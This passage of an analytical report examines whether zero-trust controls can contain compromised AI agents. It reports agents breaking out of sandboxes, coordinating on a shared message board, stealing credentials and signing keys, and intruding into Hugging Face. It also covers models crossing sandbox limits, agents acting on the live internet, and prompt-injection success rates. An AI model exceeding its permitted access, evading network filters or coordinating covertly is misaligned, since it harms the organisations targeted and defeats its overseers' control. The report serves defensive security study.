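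The July 19 events are good evidence that access can outlast the agent that gained it. One group of agents had ended, and the old key still worked when another model took over six days later. The events don't show whether access can survive revocation, because nobody had revoked the key, and OpenAI did not know it had lost the key.

### Sorting the failures

The table applies the previous section's test to the main controls.

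| Control | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | OpenAI gave many workloads the same package-server credential by design | Absent |
| A login for the container at Modal | The customer let anyone on the internet run code in it | Absent |
| Administrator rights on the package server | Agents obtained them through one flaw in June and another in July | Faulty |
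| Safe processing of datasets at Hugging Face | Malicious datasets made workers reveal data and run commands | Faulty |
| Response to alerts at OpenAI | Staff understood much of the June 27 alert and let the test continue | Faulty |
| Network restriction on Hugging Face's code | Agents joined the internal network with a stolen credential | Insufficient, but a perimeter control |
| Limits on what package users can do | Agents ran a message board with ordinary permissions | Insufficient, or arguably absent |

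The shared credential is the clearest case of poor deployment. A server can't use a credential to tell workloads apart if many of them send the same one. In June, agents also used the credential as their first step toward administrator rights. But OpenAI removed it from new workloads after the outage, and the board and the internet access both returned within days, so the credential doesn't explain everything.

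The open container at Modal was also the result of a simple omission. Modal's technology chief told Reuters, in a statement reproduced by Willison, that a customer had published an endpoint without authentication and that Modal's own isolation had held.

The broken controls caused most of the damage. JFrog's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, as Willison (2026) points out. The dates allow a rough comparison of how long it took to find such faults and how long it took to repair them. The server was rebuilt on July 6, a little over nine days after the agents first gained administrator access on June 26. The agents then took a little over seven days to become administrators again by another route. They were slightly faster than the repairs, but OpenAI could have begun repairs on June 27, and it kept a complicated server within reach of agents chosen for their hacking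 ability. A rich company could maintain a much better deployment, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether such a deployment would also have failed.

One item in the table supports zero trust. Hugging Face protected its code repositories partly by network location. Agents used a stolen key to enroll the container at Modal in the company's internal network, then copied code they couldn't reach before. In its standard, NIST warns against trust based on network location. A system that also checked each device's condition and ownership might have refused an unknown container, even one with a valid key.

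The message board is the hardest to classify. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they communicated anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent could post with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and that, as they understand it, the server isn't explicitly designed to keep its users apart. On this view the control was insufficient, because an administrator who gave each agent only the permissions its task required would still have let it post.

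A defender of zero trust can reply that a control was missing. OpenAI could have given each agent its own package server, which is consistent with NIST's advice to keep the trusted area behind an enforcement point small. OpenAI's list of the risks that its sandbox controls were meant to address also includes uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of network activity, but not communication between agents. If nobody specified a control against that communication, the incident can't be a case of such a control working as specified.

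The board is fairly strong evidence against the common practice of fixing permissions in advance, because permissions that looked harmless for one agent let a thousand agents organize. It is weaker evidence against the NIST standard, because separating the agents from the start would have fit that standard better.

The board could not have caused the intrusion without the flaws, because agents that could only talk to each other would have stayed in their sandboxes. How much the board added is uncertain. A single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's data, which suggests that some of the attack would have happened without the board. But that agent had taken up a search that others had proposed there, and Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Running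 the same agents against the same flaws with the board closed would be the obvious way to find out, but nobody has reported doing this.

### What held

Several controls blocked agents for a while, but in each case agents later found another way. On July 9, an agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then went through the package server instead. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed on July 6, and some attempts to regain administrator rights failed on July 9.

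Hugging Face's filters rejected some early requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. The agents got around this by sending traffic through the container at Modal. Koning proposed a location rule of this kind after the Drift theft. At Hugging Face, the filter slowed the agents only until they had a machine somewhere else.

Limits on individual identities sometimes worked better. One agent obtained the temporary credentials of a Hugging Face worker and could read information about that machine, but the system denied its attempts to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets. The limits kept the blast radius small, as planned. On other workers, agents found credentials with wider rights, and the same cluster technology did not contain them.

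Some of the worst possible outcomes did not occur. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images and found them clean, and it found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. Agents changed one private code repository and proposed merging the change, but the change never reached production. At OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted software image on the package server with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement, though this may have been luck, since a restart at the wrong moment could have loaded it.

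Revoking credentials also worked well. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some of the remaining agents noted that they had lost access, and one told the board that a token no longer worked. OpenAI mentions various other failed attempts but gives no total, so the share of the agents' actions that failed is unknown.

### Competing readings

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorization. It concludes that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attack paths that people miss when they assess each weakness separately. It still treats the case as a reason to add to and improve existing defenses, saying that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain "as vital as ever" and recommending several independent layers of them.

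Parts of OpenAI's account serve the company's interests. OpenAI says the agents broke into "hardened production environments", which makes its models look formidable and its own lapse look harder to avoid. Hugging Face's repairs suggest the environments were less hardened than that. After the intrusion, which took place over a weekend, Hugging Face closed two paths that let a dataset run code, tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. But OpenAI also disclosed that it failed to act on early signals, and that admission is more credible because it reflects badly on the company.

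Hugging Face emphasizes speed and cost. It argues that autonomous tools make long, many-sided attacks cheap and that defenders need AI to keep up. It relied on a language model that sorted security alerts to detect the intrusion, and it used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. Safety filters on commercial models blocked analysis of the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. This experience supports using AI in defense, but it is only weak evidence about whether access controls were adequate. Hugging Face lost credentials across several clusters even though it detected the attack.

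Companies' limited view of what their agents do was only part of the problem, though Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* treats it as the main one. OpenAI missed the theft of its signing key, but its staff had seen the message board in May and again in June and did not recognize it as dangerous.

Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the case shows nothing special about AI. Horatau calls it a classic failure of isolation, because every agent could reach a shared component with network access. Browser makers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually break a sandbox and have built further defenses behind it. Horatau's argument is close to the SANS view that the old fundamentals would have been enough. It explains the escape from OpenAI well but the cooperation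 less well, because a conventional threat model for a sandbox covers hostile code trying to get out and doesn't usually include a thousand separate programs that find each other, divide up the work and share what they steal.

Wijk and colleagues focus on that cooperation and take no position on the controls. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the extent of the compromise, so their work does not independently confirm that any particular defense failed.

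If Horatau is right that the shared server was the main problem, the same agents should fail in an environment without one. OpenAI could test this because it has since removed the server from its research environment.

### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure what its models could do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could cut the models' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. This result is about how often agents try to break in, not whether access controls stop them. A criminal running an open-weight model could turn such safeguards off.

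About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work in groups, and never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. One Sol agent repeated the technique for running commands on a Hugging Face worker, so the danger is not limited to unreleased models. But agents were sharing methods on the board, so Sol may not have found the technique by itself.

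The outside investigation was serious but limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and read almost nothing from before July 7 or after July 13. Claims about the notes in May, the ignored alert on June 27 and the reuse of old keys on July 19 therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the investigators' report, although the investigators say that, apart from the removals they mark, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

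Because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them, since instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. They estimate that their records cover slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, so the counts of agents and messages are best treated as approximate.

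Neither company's systems were a clean test of zero trust. OpenAI relied on a boundary around its sandboxes and trusted a shared server behind it, and Hugging Face still used network location to protect some of its code. OpenAI also launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that lasted for days, but withheld the exact figures, so nobody outside the company can work out how much computing power another attacker would need to do the same.

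## Does a compromised agent's reach stay within its limits?

The Hugging Face intrusion relied too heavily on missing and broken controls to show how far an agent would get in a well-run system. Controlled tests are better evidence. On simulated company networks where nobody responds to alarms, the strongest agents now get past their limits almost every time. Their performance against defenders who respond is much less certain, and the main tests stop before anyone tries to revoke the agent's access.

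### Counting what an agent can reach

An administrator can measure a blast radius by drawing the system as a graph, a set of points connected by arrows. The points are identities, credentials and resources. Arrows run from an identity to each resource the policy lets it use, from a resource to each credential stored in it, and from a credential to each resource it opens. An agent's planned blast radius is what the policy deliberately opens to it, while its effective blast radius is everything it can reach by following any number of arrows.

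The calculation is simple once the graph exists. Let R₀ be the resources that the policy opens to the agent. In each round, the administrator lists the credentials stored anywhere in the current set and adds whatever they open:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {resources opened by credentials stored in Rₖ}

The first round that adds nothing ends the calculation, and the set at that point is the effective blast radius.

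Suppose an agent may use 4 resources: a wiki, a ticket system, a test database and a code repository. The repository contains a forgotten credential that opens 6 more resources. One of those is a build server, which holds a token that opens 30 production systems. The planned radius is 4, but the effective radius is 4 + 6 + 30 = 40. An auditor who reads only the agent's own permissions would miss the other 36 resources. Deleting the token would cut the effective radius to 10, and deleting the forgotten credential alone would cut it to 4.

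Software flaws also add arrows, from a resource to whatever the flaw gives access to. *AI-Speed Risk Requires Identity-Defined Reachability* (Griffiths, 2026) cites Verizon's 2026 report, in which exploited vulnerabilities were the first way in for 31% of the breaches. Unlike a permission, such an arrow exists only for an attacker who can exploit the flaw, so the effective radius depends partly on the agent's ability.

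In the example, if the agent has a probability *p* of finding and using the credential, and the same probability for the token, it reaches an average of 4 + *p* × (6 + 30*p*) resources. With the same network and policy, a weak agent with *p* = 0.1 reaches 4.9 resources on average, and a capable one with *p* = 0.9 reaches 33.7. A company that measured its effective radius with last year's models may have an outdated figure even if its permissions haven't changed since.

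Most of the work in mapping a compromised agent's reach is finding the links that let it move from one account or computer to another. Many companies manage their accounts and computers with Microsoft's Active Directory, and an intruder who takes over the directory gets access to every system and user it manages. The Stack reported that security agencies from the US, the UK and allied countries recommend open-source tools for securing it, including BloodHound, which maps attack paths through the directory as a graph.

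Such maps miss some paths. Engineers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describe a misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' workloads and data through a chain of five steps. They could follow the path once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One AI model found it for less than £150 in usage fees. At that price, owners and intruders alike can discover that an effective radius is larger than planned.

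Neither method gives a final figure. A map leaves out arrows that nobody knows about, and a red team's result gives only a minimum radius, based on what one attacker reached within one budget.

Griffiths wants organizations to shrink the graph before the policy engine makes any decisions. In this approach, nobody can open a connection to a private service until the system has checked identity, device and purpose, so the engine has to judge only the few paths that remain. Griffiths is head of strategic sales at NetFoundry, which sells this kind of networking, but the reasoning holds for any vendor's product, because the engine can't mistakenly allow access along a path that doesn't exist.

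### What thousands of attempts change

When a gap is very hard to find, a system is decently protected against a person, who may give up after a few hundred tries, but much less protected against agents that keep going. If each attempt has a probability *p* of finding a gap and the attempts are independent, the chance of finding at least one in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 2% for 200 attempts and about 83% for 17,600, which is roughly the number of actions in Hugging Face's log of the July intrusion.

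The 83% could be wrong in either direction because real attempts are not independent. They all target the same network, which may have no gap that this agent can find. Suppose half of all networks have a gap that the agent finds once in 5,000 attempts, and the other half have none. The average success rate per attempt is still 1 in 10,000, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is still about 2%. But with 17,600 attempts that chance is only about 48%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

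Learning, however, should raise a skilled agent's chance of success on each attempt over time, at least until it runs out of new approaches. A failed attempt may reveal which software a server runs, which makes the next attempt better. Agents that share notes, as OpenAI's did, also avoid repeating each other's failures.

Defenders have the largest effect on whether the agent finds a gap. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the gap and a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off an alarm that leads someone to shut the agent out for good. The agent's chance of finding the gap before it is shut out is then 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.001), or about 9%, even with an unlimited budget. It gets about 900 attempts on average, so it is very unlikely to reach 17,600. If nobody acts on the alarm, the agent can make all 17,600 attempts and has an 83% chance of finding the gap.

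Independent layers of defense also help, but how much depends on whether the agent can keep its progress. Suppose there are three layers, each with its own gap that an attempt finds 1 time in 10,000. If the agent must pass all three in a single attempt and start again after any failure, a campaign of 17,600 attempts has about a 1 in 57 million chance of success. If the agent can keep its access past each layer and work on the next from there, it needs only three successes in total, and the chance rises to about 26%. Three layers are still clearly better than one, but most of their protection is gone. The layers must also be truly independent. If one administrator password opens all three, an agent can pass them all by stealing it.

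### Agents on simulated company networks

Testers measure this reach on a cyber range, a simulated network that they let an attacker try to compromise. AISI published its hardest test so far on December 1, 2026. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted route to compromise. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

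Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the architecture. The network's corporate, management and research systems each have a separate Active Directory domain or group of domains. Its protections include single sign-on, a workstation reserved for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines.

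Each agent started on a machine with a network connection but no account in any domain. AISI told it to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research domain and gave it no hints. The agents formed hypotheses about the services they found, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) presumably gives the time of the fastest run. Few companies repair every fault within a week, and GPT-6.2 Astra could finish ten runs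 of median length in that time.

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability on this network. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, a streak that long would occur less than 5% of the time. But all 23 successes came on one network with one set of weaknesses, so they don't show how many other networks the model could compromise.

Some of those weaknesses were serious. A mistake in the range's router let the agents make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could contact protected services and domain controllers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials from an intruder on the same machine, because it worked poorly with the software that simulated the network. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. Software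 monitored each machine for attacks, but no person or AI system responded to what it detected.

Zero Energy therefore does not refute the assumption of a bounded blast radius. A refutation would require isolation and credential storage to work as specified, but here isolation was faulty and credential storage was partly absent. The router's mistake also mattered only because access to the network depended partly on where a connection came from. Under the design Griffiths recommends, a connection that seemed to come from inside would still have needed an identity before any service answered. Repeating the runs with the router corrected and Credential Guard on would show how much these weaknesses helped the agents.

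The result counts toward a different criticism of zero trust, that agents may find flaws faster than any organization can repair them. This network contained an unintended flaw even though specialists built it, a national security agency helped review it, and it was small and had none of the clutter of a real company's network.

Zero Energy has no fixed route, so AISI cannot count an agent's steps along it. Step counts come from an easier range called "The Last Ones", a simulated attack of 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution, by an Anthropic model, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results in May for a newer version of the same model. In July, AISI and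 its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an open-weight Chinese model for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The agents could use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt.

| Results by | Model | Complete solutions | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
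| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| July 2026 | Most capable US models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

No defenders were active in these runs, and agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI said it had tested attacks on small, weakly defended networks. The range's builders also deliberately included a route through it. The range is most useful for showing how quickly agents improve and how their reach grows with the token budget, since Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit.

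AI agents have improved enough that some careful judgments of them are already out of date. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduced an open set of ranges in June, concluded that the leading systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". Six months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect record on a harder kind of network than The Last Ones.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of the company's network attack simulations, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, was 52%, against 51% for the older model. If these results hold on real networks, agents have become better at getting through a network but no harder to notice, so an organization that acts on its alarms could still cut many attacks short. Irregular also saw no successful attack on its fully hardened targets.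 This is consistent with AISI's result, because AISI's range was hardened in most respects but lacked protections that a real company could have switched on.

### Human testers and the Navy's zero trust network

The best-known tests of a working zero trust system used human attackers and were not designed to measure how far a compromised agent can reach. They targeted Flank Speed, the US Navy's Microsoft-based cloud service for unclassified work. According to PEO Digital, the office responsible for Flank Speed, the Navy built it from scratch around zero trust because the pandemic created an urgent need for remote work.

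The US Department of Defense divides zero trust into 152 activities, 91 "target" and 61 "advanced". Testers assessed the Flank Speed service against the target activities in summer 2023, then against all 152 in spring 2024. NIWC Atlantic, a Navy engineering center that took part, reports two months of preparation and a month of testing. Flank Speed achieved all 91 target activities and 60 of the 61 advanced ones. Microsoft (2025) presents this as full compliance with the target level three years ahead of schedule.

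These were purple-team assessments, in which a red team and the defenders work together. The 16th Air Force, which uses the same kind of assessment, says the two sides stay in constant contact, repair problems as they find them and immediately run the test again. Although this is a sensible way to improve a network, it doesn't reliably show how far an intruder would have got, because the defenders know what is coming and the final score may reflect the system after repairs.

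The Navy's 60 out of 61 and AISI's 12 out of 12 aren't comparable. The Navy's score counts how many parts of the design were present and working, while AISI's counts how often an attacker reached a goal. Flank Speed had active defenders, which Zero Energy lacked. The attackers also differed, since a human team can work only so many hours in a month. The participants in the Navy's test included the Navy, its engineering center and Microsoft, which all had an interest in a good score.

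The Navy's result still helps prepare for a better test, because assessors have already checked Flank Speed's controls one by one. If a capable agent took over one ordinary account on a copy of that system and got past the planned limits on its reach, the failure would be hard to blame on a faulty deployment. If the agent repeatedly failed to get past those limits while defenders responded as usual, that would be the best evidence so far that zero trust can contain such an agent.

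### Willingness to cross a boundary

Some tests measure whether an agent tries to leave its limits. Anthropic put its models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported rates of 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5 (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

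The drop from 39% to about 3% is large, and fewer attempts mean fewer chances to find a gap. But the drop reflects the models' choices, and a model with a 3% rate could have the same effective blast radius as one with a 39% rate. Because Anthropic had weakened the sandbox, a model that tried to get the outside files could often succeed, so the test doesn't show how well a sound sandbox would have held.

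Low rates also add up over many sessions. If everyday sessions were as tempting as the test scenarios, 22 independent sessions with Mythos 5.2 would give an even chance that at least one crossed the boundary, and 100 would give about a 96% chance. Everyday work is presumably less tempting, so the real chances are probably lower, but an organization that runs thousands of agents can't ignore a 3% rate. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

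An attacker who plants instructions in a document tries to make the agent treat a forbidden action as part of its job. How often the agent crosses boundaries without an attacker's influence may then be a poor guide to what it will do, and the planned limits have to hold without relying on the model to respect them.

An accident at AISI in July 2026 shows the difference between an agent's willingness to exceed its limits and its ability to do so. AISI was comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It kept the agents in virtual machines, apart from its other systems, but gave them internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. In 10 of the runs, about 8%, agents took actions on the live internet that nobody had intended, according to Mobile Europe. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The agents were willing, but every attempt was unsuccessful, according to AISI's technical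 report, which Willison quotes.

The people and companies that received the traffic deserve part of the credit for the zero successes, because AISI's own network let it out. The only restriction on the agents' internet access was a rule about the task, which was not an enforcement point. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes made before they resumed: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of test design. Tighter control of internet access reduces what an agent can reach, whatever the agent is inclined to do.

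### How long access lasts

The damage a compromised agent can do also depends on how long it keeps its access. Many systems issue tokens that a service can check without asking the issuer. This is fast, but such a token works until it expires, even if the issuer has cancelled it. If a token lasts one hour and is cancelled at a random moment, an intruder keeps access for another 30 minutes on average and 60 at most. If services also fetch a list of cancelled tokens every five minutes, the intruder keeps access for at most five minutes after the cancellation.

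A half-hour delay was tolerable when intruders typed commands by hand, but on the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents together averaged about 320 logged actions an hour. At that rate, a token with an hour left allows about 320 more actions, and one with five minutes left allows about 27. Griffiths recommends that systems alert each other when the status of a session, credential or device changes. An existing standard, the Shared Signals Framework, supports this. An enforcement point that receives an alert can suspend or end an active session.

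Short token lifetimes don't help much if the intruder controls the source of the tokens. Public Sector Network's *Two decades on, Active Directory requires a modern defence strategy* describes attacks in which the intruder takes over the account behind Active Directory's login tickets and can then forge tickets that never expire. Other techniques leave a way back in that can stay hidden long after the first breach. Agents gained a similar power when they took a signing key from OpenAI's package server, and the key still worked for another group of agents six days later.

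Revoking the wrong thing can leave resources open, just as revoking too late can. In the example with 40 resources, an administrator who cancels the agent's identity at once closes the 4 resources that the policy had opened to it. But if the agent has copied the credential and the token, and both work from any machine, the other 36 stay open. To close them, the administrator would have to cancel every credential stored in the effective radius and any account or key that the agent created. The list of what to cancel is only as complete and accurate as the map or logs used to compile it.

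Griffiths has a partial answer. An ordinary password or token works for anyone who holds a copy, but a cryptographic identity requires its holder to prove possession of a private key, which a system can tie to one device or workload. A stolen copy is then useless elsewhere, and access to the 36 resources would end when the administrator shut down the agent's machine. This protection does not help if the agent does its damage from that machine before the shutdown.

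An attacker who has tampered with an agent's memory, which may include its conversation history, working files and notes to itself, can still influence the agent after access has ended. This can happen even when identities are managed well. *Agyn*, the open-source platform that gives each agent its own certificate, by default stops an agent and deletes its network identity after five minutes of inactivity, but keeps its storage and conversation history. The next message starts a new instance with a new identity and the old memory.

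Keeping the conversation history when a new instance replaces an old one is reasonable, because users expect an agent to remember their work. But if the old instance recorded a planted instruction, the new one will read it while holding a valid credential, so revoking the old credential doesn't remove the threat. *Agyn* also lets administrators keep an agent's definition in version-controlled files, so they can undo a tampered prompt as they would a bad code change. That definition doesn't include the conversation history. To clean the history, administrators would have to delete it or restore a copy from before the compromise, which requires knowing when the compromise began.

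### Revoke everything and see what remains

The decisive test of a bounded radius starts where the cyber ranges stop. AISI's agents had won once they held the administrator's credential, and nobody then tried to take it back. A fuller test could go like this:

1. The organization writes down the planned blast radius, the controls that should enforce it and the longest acceptable delay after revocation.
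2. A red team takes over one agent and lets it work with a stated model, budget and time limit, while defenders respond as they normally would. Investigators record every resource it reaches and every credential it copies or creates.
3. The organization revokes everything it knows about. It ends all sessions, deletes the agent's identity, replaces the credentials and signing keys that the agent could have touched, and removes unfamiliar accounts.
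4. The red team tries every credential it kept, after one minute, one hour, one day and one week, and counts the resources that still open.
5. The organization starts new agents on ordinary tasks, some with the memory and files that the old agent left behind and some with clean copies. Investigators who don't know which is which compare their behavior.

The fourth step produces a curve of remaining access over time. If revocation works well, the curve falls to zero within the delay the organization promised. If it levels off above zero, the organization missed something, and the investigators have to find out what. Access that survives the complete written procedure counts against the design, but if someone forgot to revoke a key that was on the organization's own list, the fault is in the deployment.

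The fifth step needs the clean group because agents sometimes exceed their limits even with clean memory. Suppose that happens in 3% of clean sessions. With 300 sessions in each group, chance could plausibly explain a rate of 4% among agents with the old memory, but not a rate of 9%. If neither group misbehaved in 300 sessions, the true rate in each could still be as high as about 1%. An attacker might also have written an instruction that takes effect only on a certain date or for a certain customer, which ordinary tasks would never trigger. Investigators can partly address this by planting such instructions in another copy of the memory and checking whether the test catches them.

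Few companies would revoke every credential in a live system for an experiment, because that would interrupt everyone's work. A copy of the system is safer to test but tends to lack the forgotten keys and old accounts that extend a compromised agent's reach. A purple team could instead test the real system one department at a time, fixing what it finds before moving on. This would miss any path that runs through two departments, unless the team kept the credentials from each stage and tried them again in the next.

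## Can a valid credential show that a request is legitimate?

A valid credential shows who is asking and what they are allowed to do, but not why they are asking. Someone who plants instructions in a document can therefore make an agent send a request with valid credentials that its user never wanted. In the hardest recent test, attackers succeeded in about a third of scenarios against the most resistant model and in nearly all scenarios against several others. Stronger checks reduce the rate, sometimes to zero, so the evidence counts more against systems that check only identity, device and permission than against verification in general.

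### Four questions about one request

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize a supplier's brochure, which contains an instruction for AI assistants to book a sales call. The agent treats the instruction as part of its job and sends a request to the company calendar with its own valid token. The calendar accepts the token and books the meeting, although nobody at the company asked for it.

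A check on the calendar request could try to establish four things:

| Question | What the policy engine can examine | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the request? | The token, the certificate and the condition of the machine | The employee's agent |
| Does that identity hold the permission? | The rules for the calendar | Yes |
| Whose wishes does the request carry out? | Usually nothing, because the request doesn't record where the idea came from | The supplier's |
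| Does the request serve the assigned task? | A written description of the task, if one exists | No |

Ordinary zero trust answers the first two questions. A contextual engine also compares the request with past behavior, but one more calendar meeting is hardly unusual. A thief with a stolen token makes the engine answer the first question wrongly, but tying the token to one device can correct that. In the brochure example, the engine answers the first two questions correctly, so better authentication would only confirm its decision.

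The last two questions need separate answers. If the employee asks for a sales call after all, the request is what they want, although it has nothing to do with the summary. If the employee asks the agent to arrange a call and the brochure tricks it into inviting a competitor, the request looks like part of the task but serves someone else.

### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the nearly true story of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler collected statistics about its own use, so the operating system gave it permission to write files in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because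 the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own license and the rights of whoever ran it. The compiler could not specify which of the two it was using for a particular file.

Tymshare's first repair was a command that let the compiler "switch hats" and open a file explicitly on the user's authority. The system would then refuse access to the billing file. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorize their holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't provide one, so the compiler can't mistakenly use its own authority to write the user's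 output there.

Prompt injection creates a similar confusion. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a brochure as parts of one text, and it may follow instructions from either. At Tymshare, checking the rights of the person giving the compiler orders would have prevented the damage, because that person lacked the authority. In the brochure example, checking the employee's rights would not stop the supplier, because the employee is allowed to book a meeting and the supplier uses that authority through the agent.

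### How often planted instructions work

Agents did badly in early competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, more than 62,000 of which succeeded. Attackers succeeded 27.1% of the time when they planted instructions in outside material and 5.7% of the time when they addressed the agent directly. Only about 3.4% of all attacks succeeded, so both rates must use a smaller base.

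Defenses published around that time were weaker than their developers' tests suggested. The developers had used fixed lists of attacks, which almost never worked. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve of these defenses against attackers who adjusted their approach after each failure, and these attackers succeeded over 90% of the time, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*.

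Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests, later held one on planted instructions, together with several AI developers and the UK and US government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. The agents handled email and shopping, wrote code, or operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

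Only 1 in 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 worked, but attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios. The contest favored attackers, who saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Gray Swan later made a benchmark from 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a 1.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against that model. The chance was 9.2% for the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. The benchmark replays attacks written for other models, so it shares the weakness of the fixed lists that *The Attacker Moves Second* criticized.

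Two newer tests use attackers that adapt. In one, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. In the other, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a swarm of 16 agents that share notes and copy each other's best results. The swarm could query the target model up to 320 times in each of 100 scenarios.

| Test | Target model | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken at least once |
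|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 without added safeguards | 200 | 38 of 40 |
| Trained attacker, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 with added safeguards | 200 | 36 of 40 |
| Swarm | Gemini 4 Argon | Up to 320 | 34 of 100 |
| Swarm | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Up to 320 | 90 of 100 |
| Swarm | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Up to 320 | 99 of 100 each |

The two tests aren't comparable, because their scenarios and attackers differ. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defenses Google normally uses to protect its Gemini models. In a smaller experiment with those defenses on, a weaker attacker still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries.

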